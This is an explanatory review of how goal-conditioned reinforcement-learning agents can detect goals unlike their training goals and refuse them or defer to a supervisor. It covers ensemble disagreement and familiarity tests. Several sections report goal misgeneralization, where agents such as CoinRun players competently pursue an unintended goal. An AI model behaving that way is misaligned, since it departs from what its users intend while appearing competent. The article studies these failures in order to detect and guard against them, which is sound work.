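# Detecting and Declining Unfamiliar Goals in Goal-Conditioned Agents

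## Goal-conditioned agents and the goals they were trained on

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The rule it learns for picking actions is called its policy. Most agents learn a single task, which their designers set through the reward. A goal-conditioned agent's policy takes a goal as input along with the current state, so a single agent can push a box to any spot on a table, or walk to any room in a building, depending on the goal it is given.

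A user can give the agent a goal unlike any in its training, and the policy will convert it into actions as it does a familiar one. Those actions sometimes achieve the goal, but the agent may instead competently pursue something else. To catch such goals before the agent acts, researchers have proposed comparing the predictions of separately trained networks, modeling which goals were common in training, or training a network to estimate whether the agent can reach the goal. When a goal fails the check, the agent refuses it or asks a person.

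Suppose designers train an agent to walk to red, blue and green doors on a small grid of squares, naming one colour at the start of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Some of the training grids also contain purple doors, but nobody tells the agent to go to one, and it never reaches one by accident. After training, a user tells it to go to the purple door.

### The policy and the value function

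An ordinary policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) also depends on a goal g, which stays fixed for the whole episode. Each goal has its own reward. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark convention of giving the agent 0 on reaching the goal and −1 on every other step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Under this reward, the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

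The value function Q(s,a,g) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy towards g afterwards:

Q(s,a,g) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, an agent that will collect ten penalties before it arrives has a value of about −9.6, and one that will never arrive has a value of −100. Under this convention, Q is close to an estimate of travel time. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed learning such values with a single network over both states and goals. They reasoned that nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network can estimate the value of a goal it was not trained on from the values of nearby goals.

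### Coordinates, images and sentences

Goals are usually given as coordinates, images or sentences. Coordinates are the simplest. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. Each goal was three numbers giving the object's desired position, which it had to reach within a fixed tolerance. Coordinate goals often describe only part of the state. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose goal specifies its centre of mass but not its limbs. An image goal is a picture of the desired state, and a sentence goal is an instruction such as "go to the purple door".

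A goal encoder, usually a neural network, turns any of these into a list of numbers called the goal embedding. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents that take sentences typically learn the embedding together with the policy, while for images designers often use a generative model trained on pictures of states. In the standard design, the policy joins the embedding to the state and feeds both through an ordinary network.

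The encoding determines how "purple" enters the door agent's policy. If the designers describe colours by their red, green and blue components, red is (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1), and purple is (0.5, 0, 0.5), halfway between two familiar goals. If they give each colour its own slot, purple's slot was always zero in training, so the weights on it were never updated and keep their random initial values. If they write the goal as a sentence, the purple command differs from a training command by one word. All three are valid inputs, and the policy outputs an action for each.

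An agent can reach familiar goals about as often after its goal embedding has lost much of its geometry, so high success on those goals is weak evidence that the embedding is sound. Sakib and colleagues represented goals in simulated mazes by their exact shortest-path distances to a set of landmarks, then added noise. The heaviest noise on long distances made the representation rank far-off goals in roughly reverse order, but success fell by only 6.4 points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with the other, and the confidence intervals for both changes included zero. By contrast, adding features of the agent's own position raised success on one maze from 32 to 84 percent. The agents were tested in the mazes that supplied their training data, so these results don't directly show how agents handle unfamiliar goals.

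### Where training goals come from

In the basic setup, a script samples a goal at the start of each episode and commands the agent to pursue it. Most modern methods also relabel episodes. They store an episode again as if a goal the agent actually achieved had been the command, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes a successful example of another. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings, rely more on relabelling. In the setup of Sakib and colleagues, all the goals come from relabelling, so every training goal is a state reached in the recordings. Many robot policies learn by copying demonstrations without a reward signal, and the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes the same policy π(a|s,g) and relabelling for them.

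The training support is the set of goals, or of state-goal pairs, that appear in the training data with non-negligible frequency. Pairs matter because an agent encounters only a small fraction of the possible combinations in training. If green doors appeared only on north walls in training, a green door on a south wall creates a pair outside the support, even though the colour is familiar.

Experimenters can choose goals so that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ones is sharp. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places 20 training goals on two arcs in the right half of a plane, at radii 0.8 and 1.2, and 10 out-of-support goals in the left half at radius 1.6. (In meta-reinforcement learning the agent works out its task from a little experience, so this is not goal conditioning in the strict sense.) In other settings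 the boundary is less clear, partly because "non-negligible" has no exact threshold. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), a paper on learning from graphs, treats regions of zero density and of very low density alike, as inputs effectively never seen in training, but what counts as very low is still a judgement.

A goal the agent has never seen can still lie within the support of its training distribution. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a toy task in which the agent flips bits in a string until it matches a target. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets, so practically every target is new to the agent, but it comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Their method solved the task easily.

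The convex hull of the training goals is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Whether a goal lies inside it is a poor test of familiarity for images and embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, more than 99 percent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 5 percent of its radius, so a new sample almost always lands beyond the old ones in some direction. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, new samples almost surely fall outside the hull, even when they come from the training distribution. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found the same for a considerable share of samples in datasets with as few as 23 dimensions, and warns against treating everything outside the hull as out-of-distribution. The hull test can also accept unfamiliar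 goals. In the door example, purple lies inside the hull because it is halfway between red and blue, but the agent has no experience of it as a goal.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, on levels where the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and competently navigated to the right-hand end.

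These agents had no goal input, and only the state changed, through the coin's position. The case still isolates the difference between failing and succeeding at the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for agents that keep the capabilities the intended goal needs, which excludes agents that break down or act at random. One agent in the paper learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and earned roughly zero reward. When it was paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still followed competently and so did worse, accumulating negative reward.

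Training can accept an agent that pursues a proxy goal even when a few training levels separate that proxy from the true goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for a proxy goal (say, "go right") can do badly on the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the shortfall in average reward at which training stops improving the policy. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy on every level is still good enough for training to stop. The theorem does not show how often training will produce such a policy. In practice, even a small share of distinguishing levels can help, as in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents'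 behaviour.

### Why naming the goal does not settle it

An explicit goal should help an agent learn what its designers want. The CoinRun agent had to infer this from rewards alone, and a command such as "get the coin" would have specified it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list goal-conditioned training with language descriptions, which Starace investigated in 2023, among the proposed mitigations for goal misgeneralization.

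The command still has to pass through the encoder and the policy, which training corrects only on the goals it includes. Two networks can score equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere, and Shah and colleagues note that the learner's built-in biases and random starting point determine which one training produces. The door agent, for example, could learn "go to the door whose colour matches the command" or "go to blue for blue, to green for green, and otherwise to red". Both rules choose the correct door for red, blue and green commands, but they differ on a purple command, which never occurred in training.

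*STEVE-1* (2023), which presents a Minecraft agent that takes a video or text prompt as its goal, reports the same kind of error. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. The paper links this to goal misgeneralization and notes that substituting a related act can be useful when the request is impossible. It also reports that the tendency weakened with more training data, but leaves measuring that trend to future work. The error can also arise entirely when the agent translates words into a goal. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) splits the agent into one part that matches the text to a target configuration and another that steers towards it, so that engineers can tell which part failed.

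Told to go to the purple door, the agent might do one of three things.

- **It reaches the purple door.** This is a real possibility. Schaul and colleagues trained a value network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it produced values good enough to reach goals in the fourth. The network already had experience of the fourth room as a place to be, though never as a place to go, and it reused what it knew about states to represent goals. Refusing here would throw away a success.
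- **It stands still**, or shuffles about. This is a failure of capability, and anyone watching will notice it.
- **It walks confidently to a red door.** For the first several steps an onlooker cannot tell this from a good run. Langosco and colleagues found a close parallel in an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials (leaving out those where the red line blocked the way). That agent too had no goal input, so the choice between colour and shape came from its training alone.

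### Uncertainty, refusal and how to score a detector

An agent that should refuse the purple door needs some sign that the goal is unfamiliar. Statisticians separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. If the floor is slippery, for example, the agent cannot predict exactly where it will land, however long it trains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on a grid of coloured doors much like this one. It targets epistemic uncertainty, as do most detectors of unfamiliar goals. A slippery floor on the way to a red door is no reason to refuse, but a lack of data about purple doors may be.

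A detector is any score with a threshold. If a goal's score exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the goal, and the agent can abstain, which means declining to act on it, or defer, which means abstaining and passing the decision to a supervisor, either a person or a stronger system. Deferring takes the supervisor's time and effort, as Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, their study of CoinRun agents that ask for help.

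A detector has two error rates at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of bad goals it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of good goals it flags. A bad goal here is one the agent would get wrong. If the agent would have reached the purple door, flagging purple is a false alarm, although it would count as a correct detection in an experiment that treats every out-of-support goal as bad.

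Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad goal scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the door agent would walk to red on a purple command, and a detector scores red 0.1, blue 0.2, green 0.4 and purple 0.3. Purple scores higher than two of the three good goals, so the AUROC is 0.67. A threshold of 0.25 flags both purple and green, for a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of one third.

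AUROC does not depend on how rare bad goals are, which matters in use. Suppose users send 1,000 commands, 20 of them bad, to a detector with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It catches 18 of the bad commands but also flags 49 of the 980 good ones, so nearly three quarters of the 67 flags a supervisor reviews are false alarms.

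## Unseen, unreachable and misread goals

An agent may succeed at an unusual goal or fail for several reasons. If it would succeed, it should go ahead. If no route to the goal exists, more training will not help, and the user needs to know that. If the agent has misread the command, the user needs to know where it is about to go. A detector that flags everything outside the training support doesn't distinguish these cases, and it may miss the misread command.

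### Four commands for the door agent

The simplest case is a purple door that the door agent reaches. The goal is unseen, but the agent can do what the user asked.

Now suppose the grid has no purple door, or has one behind a solid wall. No policy can reach this goal, so the agent should refuse. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of impossible target. Its agents use a generative model to propose their own targets while planning, but the same distinction applies to goals from a user. In the test environment, an agent crosses a grid of lava traps to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. Some proposed targets are not states of that world, such as a grid with no agent on it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. It cannot drop the sword, for example, so after picking it up, it cannot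 reach any state without one until the episode restarts. If the agent started without a sword, such states are familiar to it, so a check on the goal alone would not flag them.

Suppose next that the designers train the agent from recordings. Some run from the hall to the storeroom and others from the storeroom to the green door, but none runs from the hall to the green door. A user then sends the agent from the hall to the green door. Both places are common in the data, but the pair never occurs, because relabelling takes each goal from a later point in the same recording. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points out that a policy trained by copying in this way has no guarantee on goals that it can reach only by joining recordings together. The user can send the agent to the storeroom first and then to the green door, a remedy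 that would not help if the door were missing.

Finally, a user might say "go to the door that isn't red" on a grid with a red door and a blue one. The sentence shares most of its words with the training command "go to the red door", and a goal encoder that puts little weight on "isn't" will produce almost the same embedding for both. The agent will then walk to the red door. In the extreme case, a network ignores its goal input altogether. A reachability check would not catch the error, because the agent could have reached the blue door, and more practice at walking would not fix it. It would help if the agent named its target door before moving.

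### Familiarity and competence

These cases depend on two separate questions, whether the training data cover the goal and whether the agent would achieve it. Here, an agent is competent on a goal if it would achieve what the user asked for. This is a stricter definition than in goal misgeneralization, where an agent can be competent at the wrong thing. A familiarity test checks only whether the data cover the goal, but designers use it as a proxy for competence.

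| | Competent | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "Go to the red door", as in training. The test accepts it, correctly. | "Go to the door that isn't red", which the agent reads as "red", or a green door that a one-way gate has closed off. The test accepts it, which is a miss. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A purple door that the agent would reach. The test flags it, which is a false alarm. | A purple door when the agent would walk to red, or when the grid has no purple door. The test flags it, correctly. |

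Improving the test as a measure of familiarity removes neither the misses nor the false alarms.

The command to go from the hall to the green door can fall in either row. A test that scores only the goal will classify it as familiar, but a test that scores the state and goal together will classify it as unfamiliar. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks that show how far the two scores can differ. It tests world models, which predict what an action will do, rather than goal-conditioned policies. In one of the training tasks, an expert pushes a block into place, so whenever the agent is far from the block, it is nearly always moving towards it. In the matching test task, the agent must steer around the block. Every position and movement in the test also occurs in training, and the tasks pass checks on each factor separately, but a density model over the action,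 the agent's position and the object's position together shows that the combinations are rare.

Rare combinations did not always cause trouble, however. When Nam and colleagues gave the models the true state instead of an image, planning in open space was as good as on the original task or better. Planning always got worse on tasks that involved contact between objects, and prediction errors on these tasks often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. A test on whole combinations would flag harmless cases along with harmful ones.

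### A point agent trained on half a circle

The unfamiliar but competent cell would matter little if few goals fell in it. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measures how many do, starting with a very simple agent, a point on a plane. Its goal is a pair of coordinates, and each action moves it by at most one unit along each axis. The best policy is always to head for the goal, so an agent that learned this rule could reach any point.

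The training recordings ended mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lay all the way round that circle and all the way round a larger one of radius 20, so the lower half of the small circle and the whole of the large one were unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of learner on the same recordings:

- Behaviour cloning copies the recorded action for each state and goal.
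- GCSL also copies, after relabelling the recordings.
- WGCSL gives more weight to the actions that a value network rates highly.
- GOAT, their own method, builds on WGCSL and adds weight where several value networks disagree.
- DDPG+HER learns a value function and trains its policy towards the actions with the highest values.
- CQL+HER does the same but lowers the values of actions that are missing from the recordings, a precaution known as pessimism.

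The table gives average success rates in percent over five random starts. The point agents here learned from ten clean expert recordings. The last two columns come from simulated robot tasks.

| Method | Point, radius 10 | Point, radius 20 | Robot, 9 in-distribution tasks | Robot, 17 out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 86 | 48 | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| WGCSL | 82 | 40 | 88.1 | 62.1 |
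| GCSL | 72 | 3 | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 67 | 45 | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| CQL+HER | 39 | 1 | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| DDPG+HER | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 23.7 |

If the test goals are evenly spaced, a learner that never leaves the upper half can score at most 50 percent on the small circle. All four copying methods scored higher, so each reached part of the lower half. CQL+HER's paths stayed in the upper half. DDPG+HER overestimated the value of actions it had never seen and reached no goals. The differences among the best methods on the large circle are less certain, because GOAT's score of 48 percent has a standard deviation of 21 points.

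The pessimism in CQL+HER is a little like a built-in refusal, applied to actions rather than goals. It protects the agent from untested actions, but it also kept this agent from goals that other learners reached with the same data. Yang and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and with the clean recordings none got above 9 percent on the large circle. CQL+HER did better with fifty noisy recordings, reaching 84 percent on the small circle and 75 percent on the large one, while GOAT reached 100 and 92. Behaviour cloning did badly with noisy data because it copied the noise. With ten noisy recordings it reached only 29 percent on the small circle, while GOAT reached 94.

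Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a learned policy π can fall short of an expert policy E on new pairs of state and goal:

average of (V^E − V^π) ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ)² × [imitation error + expert gap + d₁ + sampling error]

Here V is the value of following a policy from a given start, R_max is the largest reward, and γ is the discount factor. The imitation error measures how badly the policy copies its training target, and the expert gap measures how far that target is from the true expert. The distance d₁ between the training and test distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. If the test goals lie wholly outside the training support, the right-hand side is at least 4R_max/(1−γ)². But with rewards between 0 and R_max, no policy's value can fall short of the expert's by more than R_max/(1−γ). The bound then holds for any policy, so it offers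 no assurance about fully unfamiliar goals. The proof also assumes that the expert's policy stays the same on those goals. The evidence that the point agent succeeds in the lower half therefore comes from the experiment, and its success probably depends on the rule being simple.

### The robot tasks

The benchmark for the robot columns has 26 tasks in nine groups. In each task, a simulated arm or hand has to move itself or an object to a target position, and the test uses 200 random goals. Yang and colleagues kept only the training recordings that stayed in one region, such as the right half of the table, except for the hand, where they changed the range of test goals instead. They then moved the starting position, the goal, or both outside that region.

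The 17 out-of-distribution tasks therefore mix two of the cases from the door example. In pushing, GOAT succeeded 95.9 percent of the time when the object started and had to end on the right. Success fell to 69.3 percent with an unseen goal on the left, and to 76.0 percent with a familiar goal on the right but a start on the left. The agent had never seen the object on the left, so in that last case both the state and its pairing with the goal were new. Averaged over the pushing, lifting and sliding groups with this left–right design, the figures are 90.7, 66.4 and 76.3 percent. In these groups a new goal reduced success more than a new start did, but in a pushing group split by distance the two reduced it by about the same amount.

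Success rates also varied widely among unfamiliar goals. GOAT reached 99.0 percent of unseen left-hand positions when it only had to move the gripper, but 29.0 percent of the far targets when it had to slide an object to them. A perfect familiarity test would flag both sets, even though GOAT reached nearly all the goals in the first.

A test that refused every unfamiliar goal, and never misjudged familiarity, would flag all 3,400 goals in the benchmark's 17 out-of-distribution tasks and accept all 1,800 in the other nine. GOAT would reach about 2,310 of the flagged goals and fail on about 175 of the accepted ones. If a bad goal is one the agent would fail to reach, the test has a false alarm rate of 59 percent and a miss rate of 14 percent.

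The same flags would predict failure much better for a weaker agent. Behaviour cloning fails on 78 percent of the flagged goals, but GOAT fails on only 32 percent. If a designer improves the agent but keeps the familiarity test unchanged, a larger share of the test's flags will be false alarms.

These results do not show that an agent should always try. Failure is harmless in simulation, but where it has serious consequences, a 68 percent chance of success may be too low to justify an attempt. The benchmark also records only whether the agent succeeded, so it does not show how many failures were goal misgeneralization and how many were clumsy attempts at the right goal.

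### What later work adds

Methods developed since the 2023 GOAT results have made agents competent at more unfamiliar goals. *GOPlan*, from later that year, used four of the same task groups and let the agent plan with a learned model of its surroundings. On pushing tasks with both the start and the goal on the unfamiliar side, its average return was 34.5, against 23.0 for GOAT. On lifting an object from the familiar side to the unfamiliar one, it was barely ahead, at 33.7 against 32.3, and without the planning step it scored only 27.6.

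Joining up recordings, as in the command to go from the hall to the green door, has had more attention recently. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained agents on short maze recordings that covered up to four cells, then sent them across the whole maze. They trained a generative model to predict which states the agent could reach by mixing the behaviour in different recordings, and used samples from it as extra training goals for a policy that learns by copying.

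The change raised average success from 31 to 79 percent across the mazes, and from 0 to 54 percent in the largest one. On tasks where a robot arm moves cubes or presses buttons, the copying policy averaged 44 percent when its recordings were long and varied, but only 13 percent when each recording showed a single step of the task. The imagined goals raised that 13 percent to 52 percent.

Both versions of the policy started from the same recordings, so a familiarity test built on those recordings would give a cross-maze goal the same score for both. In the largest maze, refusing such goals would have been right for the original agent but wrong more than half the time for the improved one. The test would at least have to count the imagined goals as training data, and even that might not be enough, since the improved agent still failed on 46 percent of the goals in that maze.

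### Why papers disagree on "out of distribution"

Yang and colleagues call any test distribution that differs from the training one out of distribution, so a test in which the green door is the goal more often than in training would count. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) separates that kind of shift, where only the frequencies change and the support stays the same, from new combinations of known elements, which fall outside the support. Both papers focus on which inputs the agent has seen, while other work in reinforcement learning examines whether the world still behaves as it did in training.

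Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, trace the disagreement to the number of things that can go wrong when a trained agent is used in the real world. Earlier researchers attributed failures to randomness in the environment, disturbed observations, unfamiliar states or changed physics, and each designed a detector for the cause they had identified. Prashant and colleagues sort these causes into two kinds. In state-based cases, the agent reaches a state that training covered too thinly, or one where the outcome of any action is largely random. In environment-based cases, the states look the same but actions have different effects, for instance because gravity has changed.

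The two common families of detector can give opposite results, because one measures how uncertain the agent is about the value of a state and the other measures how likely the latest transition was, given the transitions in training. Suppose gravity changes while the agent is in a state it knows well. The agent is still confident about the state's value, which it learned under the old gravity, but the next transition is very unlikely. Prashant and colleagues count this as out of distribution. They count an ordinary transition with an uncertain value as in distribution, and attribute the uncertainty to a poorly known state further along the path.

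In all four combinations they discuss, the transition check gives the verdict they treat as correct. They reach that verdict by argument, so the comparison is a defense of a definition rather than a test of it.

Their experiments show how much the choice matters. On a simulated walking robot, a detector based on uncertainty scored an AUROC of 0.877 at spotting poorly known states, but only 0.376, worse than random guessing, at detecting changes in the strength of the robot's motors. Their own detector trains several networks to reconstruct each new state from the one before it, and flags a transition when all of the networks reconstruct it badly. It scored 0.936 and 0.860 on the same two problems. For some detectors, the comparison leaves out the kind of shift they weren't designed to catch, so an overall ranking depends on which kinds of shift it includes.

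A command to go to a purple door doesn't fit neatly into either kind. The agent may be in a familiar corridor where its steps have their usual effects, so both checks can pass while it walks to the red door. The state-based definition would cover the command only if the designers treated the goal as part of the state, as Yang and colleagues do by defining their training distribution over state-goal pairs.

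Prashant and colleagues count randomness in the outcome as a reason for alarm, so their definition would also flag a slippery floor on the way to a red door, however often the agent had practised on it. That may suit an engineer who wants a machine to stop whenever its behaviour becomes unpredictable, but it would make the door agent refuse a goal it knows. A transition check also can't flag anything until the agent has taken at least one step, because it needs a transition to score.

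## Disagreement between value functions

A value function takes the goal as an input, so it can score a command before the agent moves. Suppose designers train five value functions for the door agent on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. If all five give "go to the red door" nearly the same value, the recordings probably contain enough data to determine that value. If their values for "go to the purple door" differ widely, the recordings don't contain enough. Researchers call the spread in values ensemble disagreement and use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

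### Building the score

Value functions usually learn by temporal-difference training, which corrects each prediction with the help of the next one. Take a recorded step in which an agent with goal g was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The training target for Q(s,a,g) is

r + γQ(s′,a′,g)

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′. Training moves Q(s,a,g) a little towards this target and goes on to another recorded step. Over many passes, information about the goal travels backwards from the steps that reach it to the steps that lead up to it.

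An ensemble repeats this procedure N times. Each member, Q₁ to Q_N, starts from its own random weights and builds its targets from its own predictions. The score for a state and goal is the standard deviation of the members' values:

σ(s,g) = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s,a,g) − Q̄(s,a,g))² ]

Here Q̄ is the members' average and a is the action the policy would take. Suppose the red door is ten steps away, so its correct value is about −9.6. If three members predict −9.5, −9.6 and −9.7, the score is 0.08. If they predict −12, −30 and −55 for the purple door, the score is 17.6.

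The members agree on the red door because the same recorded walks to red doors move all their predictions towards the same value, whatever their random starting weights. No recorded walk corrects their predictions for purple, so those depend on each member's leftover random weights and what it learned from other goals. If each colour has its own input slot, the members keep different random weights for purple and will probably disagree. If colours are encoded as red, green and blue components, the members may all interpolate between red and blue in the same way and agree on a wrong value.

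The members need separate targets for this to work, because a shared target would push them toward agreement even where the recordings hold no information. Zanger and colleagues also let each member choose its own next action a′, which keeps the members independent.

Some early tests of these scores used agents with no goal input and changed only the state. In 2019, Andreas Sedlmeier and colleagues found that ensembles gave more reliable scores than dropout, a method that needs less compute. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network on each pass and measures how much the output varies. The result may not hold for goals, because a network can learn to ignore its goal input. If every member of an ensemble does so, the members will agree as closely about an unfamiliar goal, such as purple, as about a familiar one, such as red.

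### Randomized priors

Different starting weights do not guarantee much spread. Networks often start with outputs close to zero, and training on red, blue and green doors may shift all the members' predictions for purple in the same direction. Randomized priors add a source of spread that training does not remove. Each member becomes the sum of a trainable network f and a random network p whose weights never change:

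Qᵢ(s,a,g) = fᵢ(s,a,g) + βpᵢ(s,a,g)

Training adjusts f until the sum fits the recordings. For example, suppose β = 1 and the correct value for a red door is −9.6. If p contributes 2 in one member and −1 in another, f learns −11.6 in the first and −8.6 in the second, so both members predict −9.6. For a purple door, p might contribute 3 and −4. Training on the recordings has not adjusted f to cancel these values, so the two predictions usually differ.

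The constant β sets the strength of the random part and so affects the size of the scores. Zanger and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 10 and used 1 for the ensembles in their experiments. A designer who changes β has to set the detector's threshold again.

### Looking past the next step

A simpler score would measure only the agent's uncertainty about its next step, for example by comparing several predictions of the next state. Zanger and colleagues call this myopic uncertainty. Suppose the door agent has walked up to the north wall many times, but its recordings never show a door there being opened. If a user sends it to a red door on the north wall, every step of the walk is familiar. A myopic score stays low until the agent reaches the door, but the user needs the warning before the agent sets out.

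The uncertainty of a value includes the later steps. A state's value is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so doubt about the next state's value passes back to the current one. Measured as a variance, it shrinks by γ² on the way:

variance at s = variance that arises at s + γ² × average variance at s′

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives a recursion of this kind whose solution equals the variance of the value function, whereas earlier versions gave only an upper bound. The recursion subtracts the average aleatoric uncertainty about the next state's value, so randomness in the environment, such as a slippery floor, should not raise the score by itself. Methods like this one need a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and their proofs assume that the agent never returns to a state it has left.

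Each ensemble member trains on its own prediction for the next step, so members that disagree about opening the north door also disagree about every earlier step of the walk. An ensemble therefore needs no separate recursion to carry the disagreement backward.

### Choosing goals to practise

An early use of this score on goals was to choose which ones an agent should practise. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, trained agents in mazes and on simulated robot arms and hands. Before each episode, their program samples a batch of candidate goals, scores each one with three value functions, and picks one with probability proportional to its score. The value functions agree on a high value for easy goals and a low value for goals far beyond the agent's ability. They disagree about goals at the edge of its ability, which it sometimes reaches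 by accident.

In the mazes, the chosen goals moved farther from the starting point as training went on. On most of the 16 simulated tasks, the agents needed less experience to learn than agents that practised on uniformly sampled goals or followed one of three other curricula.

Unreachable goals are hard for a disagreement-based detector to catch because they get a low score. One of the mazes has a central area with walls on every side. An agent that practises goals there always fails, so all the value functions should settle on the value of never arriving, and the spread between them should shrink towards zero. If low disagreement were enough for the agent to act, it would head for a wall. The detector therefore has to use the average value too. When the spread is low, a high average is a reason to go and a low average is a reason to refuse.

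*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2022) uses this pairing to give a guarantee. For each goal, its algorithm, AdaGoal, estimates the number of steps from the start and keeps an upper bound on the estimate's error. Among the goals with an estimated distance of at most L, the agent practises the one with the largest error bound, and it stops when all of those bounds are below a small number ε. With high probability, each of these goals is then reachable in at most L + ε steps on average, and the agent's policy for it takes at most ε steps longer than the best one.

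The same rule, meant to guide practice, would also work as an acceptance test. If L is 30 and ε is 0.5, a goal with an estimated distance of 20 passes when the possible error is 0.3 but fails when it is 15, because its distance is then too uncertain.

The guarantee holds in worlds with a finite number of states or, in a second version, a simple linear structure, and it requires that the agent can return to the start whenever it chooses. The number of practice steps needed grows with the cube of the range L, so doubling L takes about eight times as many. In a small demonstration, the agent could enter a second room only with probability 0.001 per attempt. AdaGoal stopped targeting that room and concentrated on the far parts of the first one.

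For neural networks, Tarbouriech and colleagues replace the error limit with the standard deviation of an ensemble and drop the condition on distance. This gives exactly the sampling scheme of Zhang and colleagues, but it loses the guarantee, since an ensemble's spread can be smaller than its error. The scheme still beat uniform sampling on two robot-arm tasks, most clearly when the practice region was larger than the region where the agent would later be tested.

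Yang and colleagues apply disagreement to recordings that already exist. Their theory recommends giving more weight to rare pairs of state and goal, so that the training data are spread evenly. Estimating how rare a pair is becomes difficult in many dimensions, and they use disagreement in its place, citing a result that the two are closely related in small problems where a table can list every state. They rescale σ to run from 0 to 1 and set the weight to

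tanh(wσ) + 0.5, with a maximum of 1

where w is a constant. A pair on which the members agree completely gets half the weight of one on which they disagree strongly. Reading high disagreement as "rare in the data" is also what a designer does when using it to detect unfamiliar goals.

In *DISCOVER*, the agent has one hard target, g*, and practises on easier goals that lead towards it. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose each practice goal g from those the agent has already achieved, by maximizing

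α[V(s₀,g) + βσ(s₀,g)] + (1−α)[V(g,g*) + βσ(g,g*)]

V is the ensemble's average value, s₀ is the starting state, and α and β are adjustable constants. This β is unrelated to the strength of a randomized prior. The left-hand bracket favours goals that the agent can probably reach from the start but is still unsure about. The right-hand bracket favours goals that seem close to the target. Agents trained this way solved mazes of up to six dimensions, while undirected exploration methods failed in more than three.

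Both uncertainty terms carry a plus sign, so uncertainty raises a goal's score. A cautious agent could instead subtract the uncertainty, scoring each goal as V(s₀,g) − βσ(s₀,g), and refuse any goal whose score was too low. The right sign depends on the consequences of failure. A failure during training uses up one episode and yields data that correct the estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues adjust α to hold the agent's success rate at a set level and found that about 50 percent worked best, but a deployed robot that failed half its commands would be useless or dangerous.

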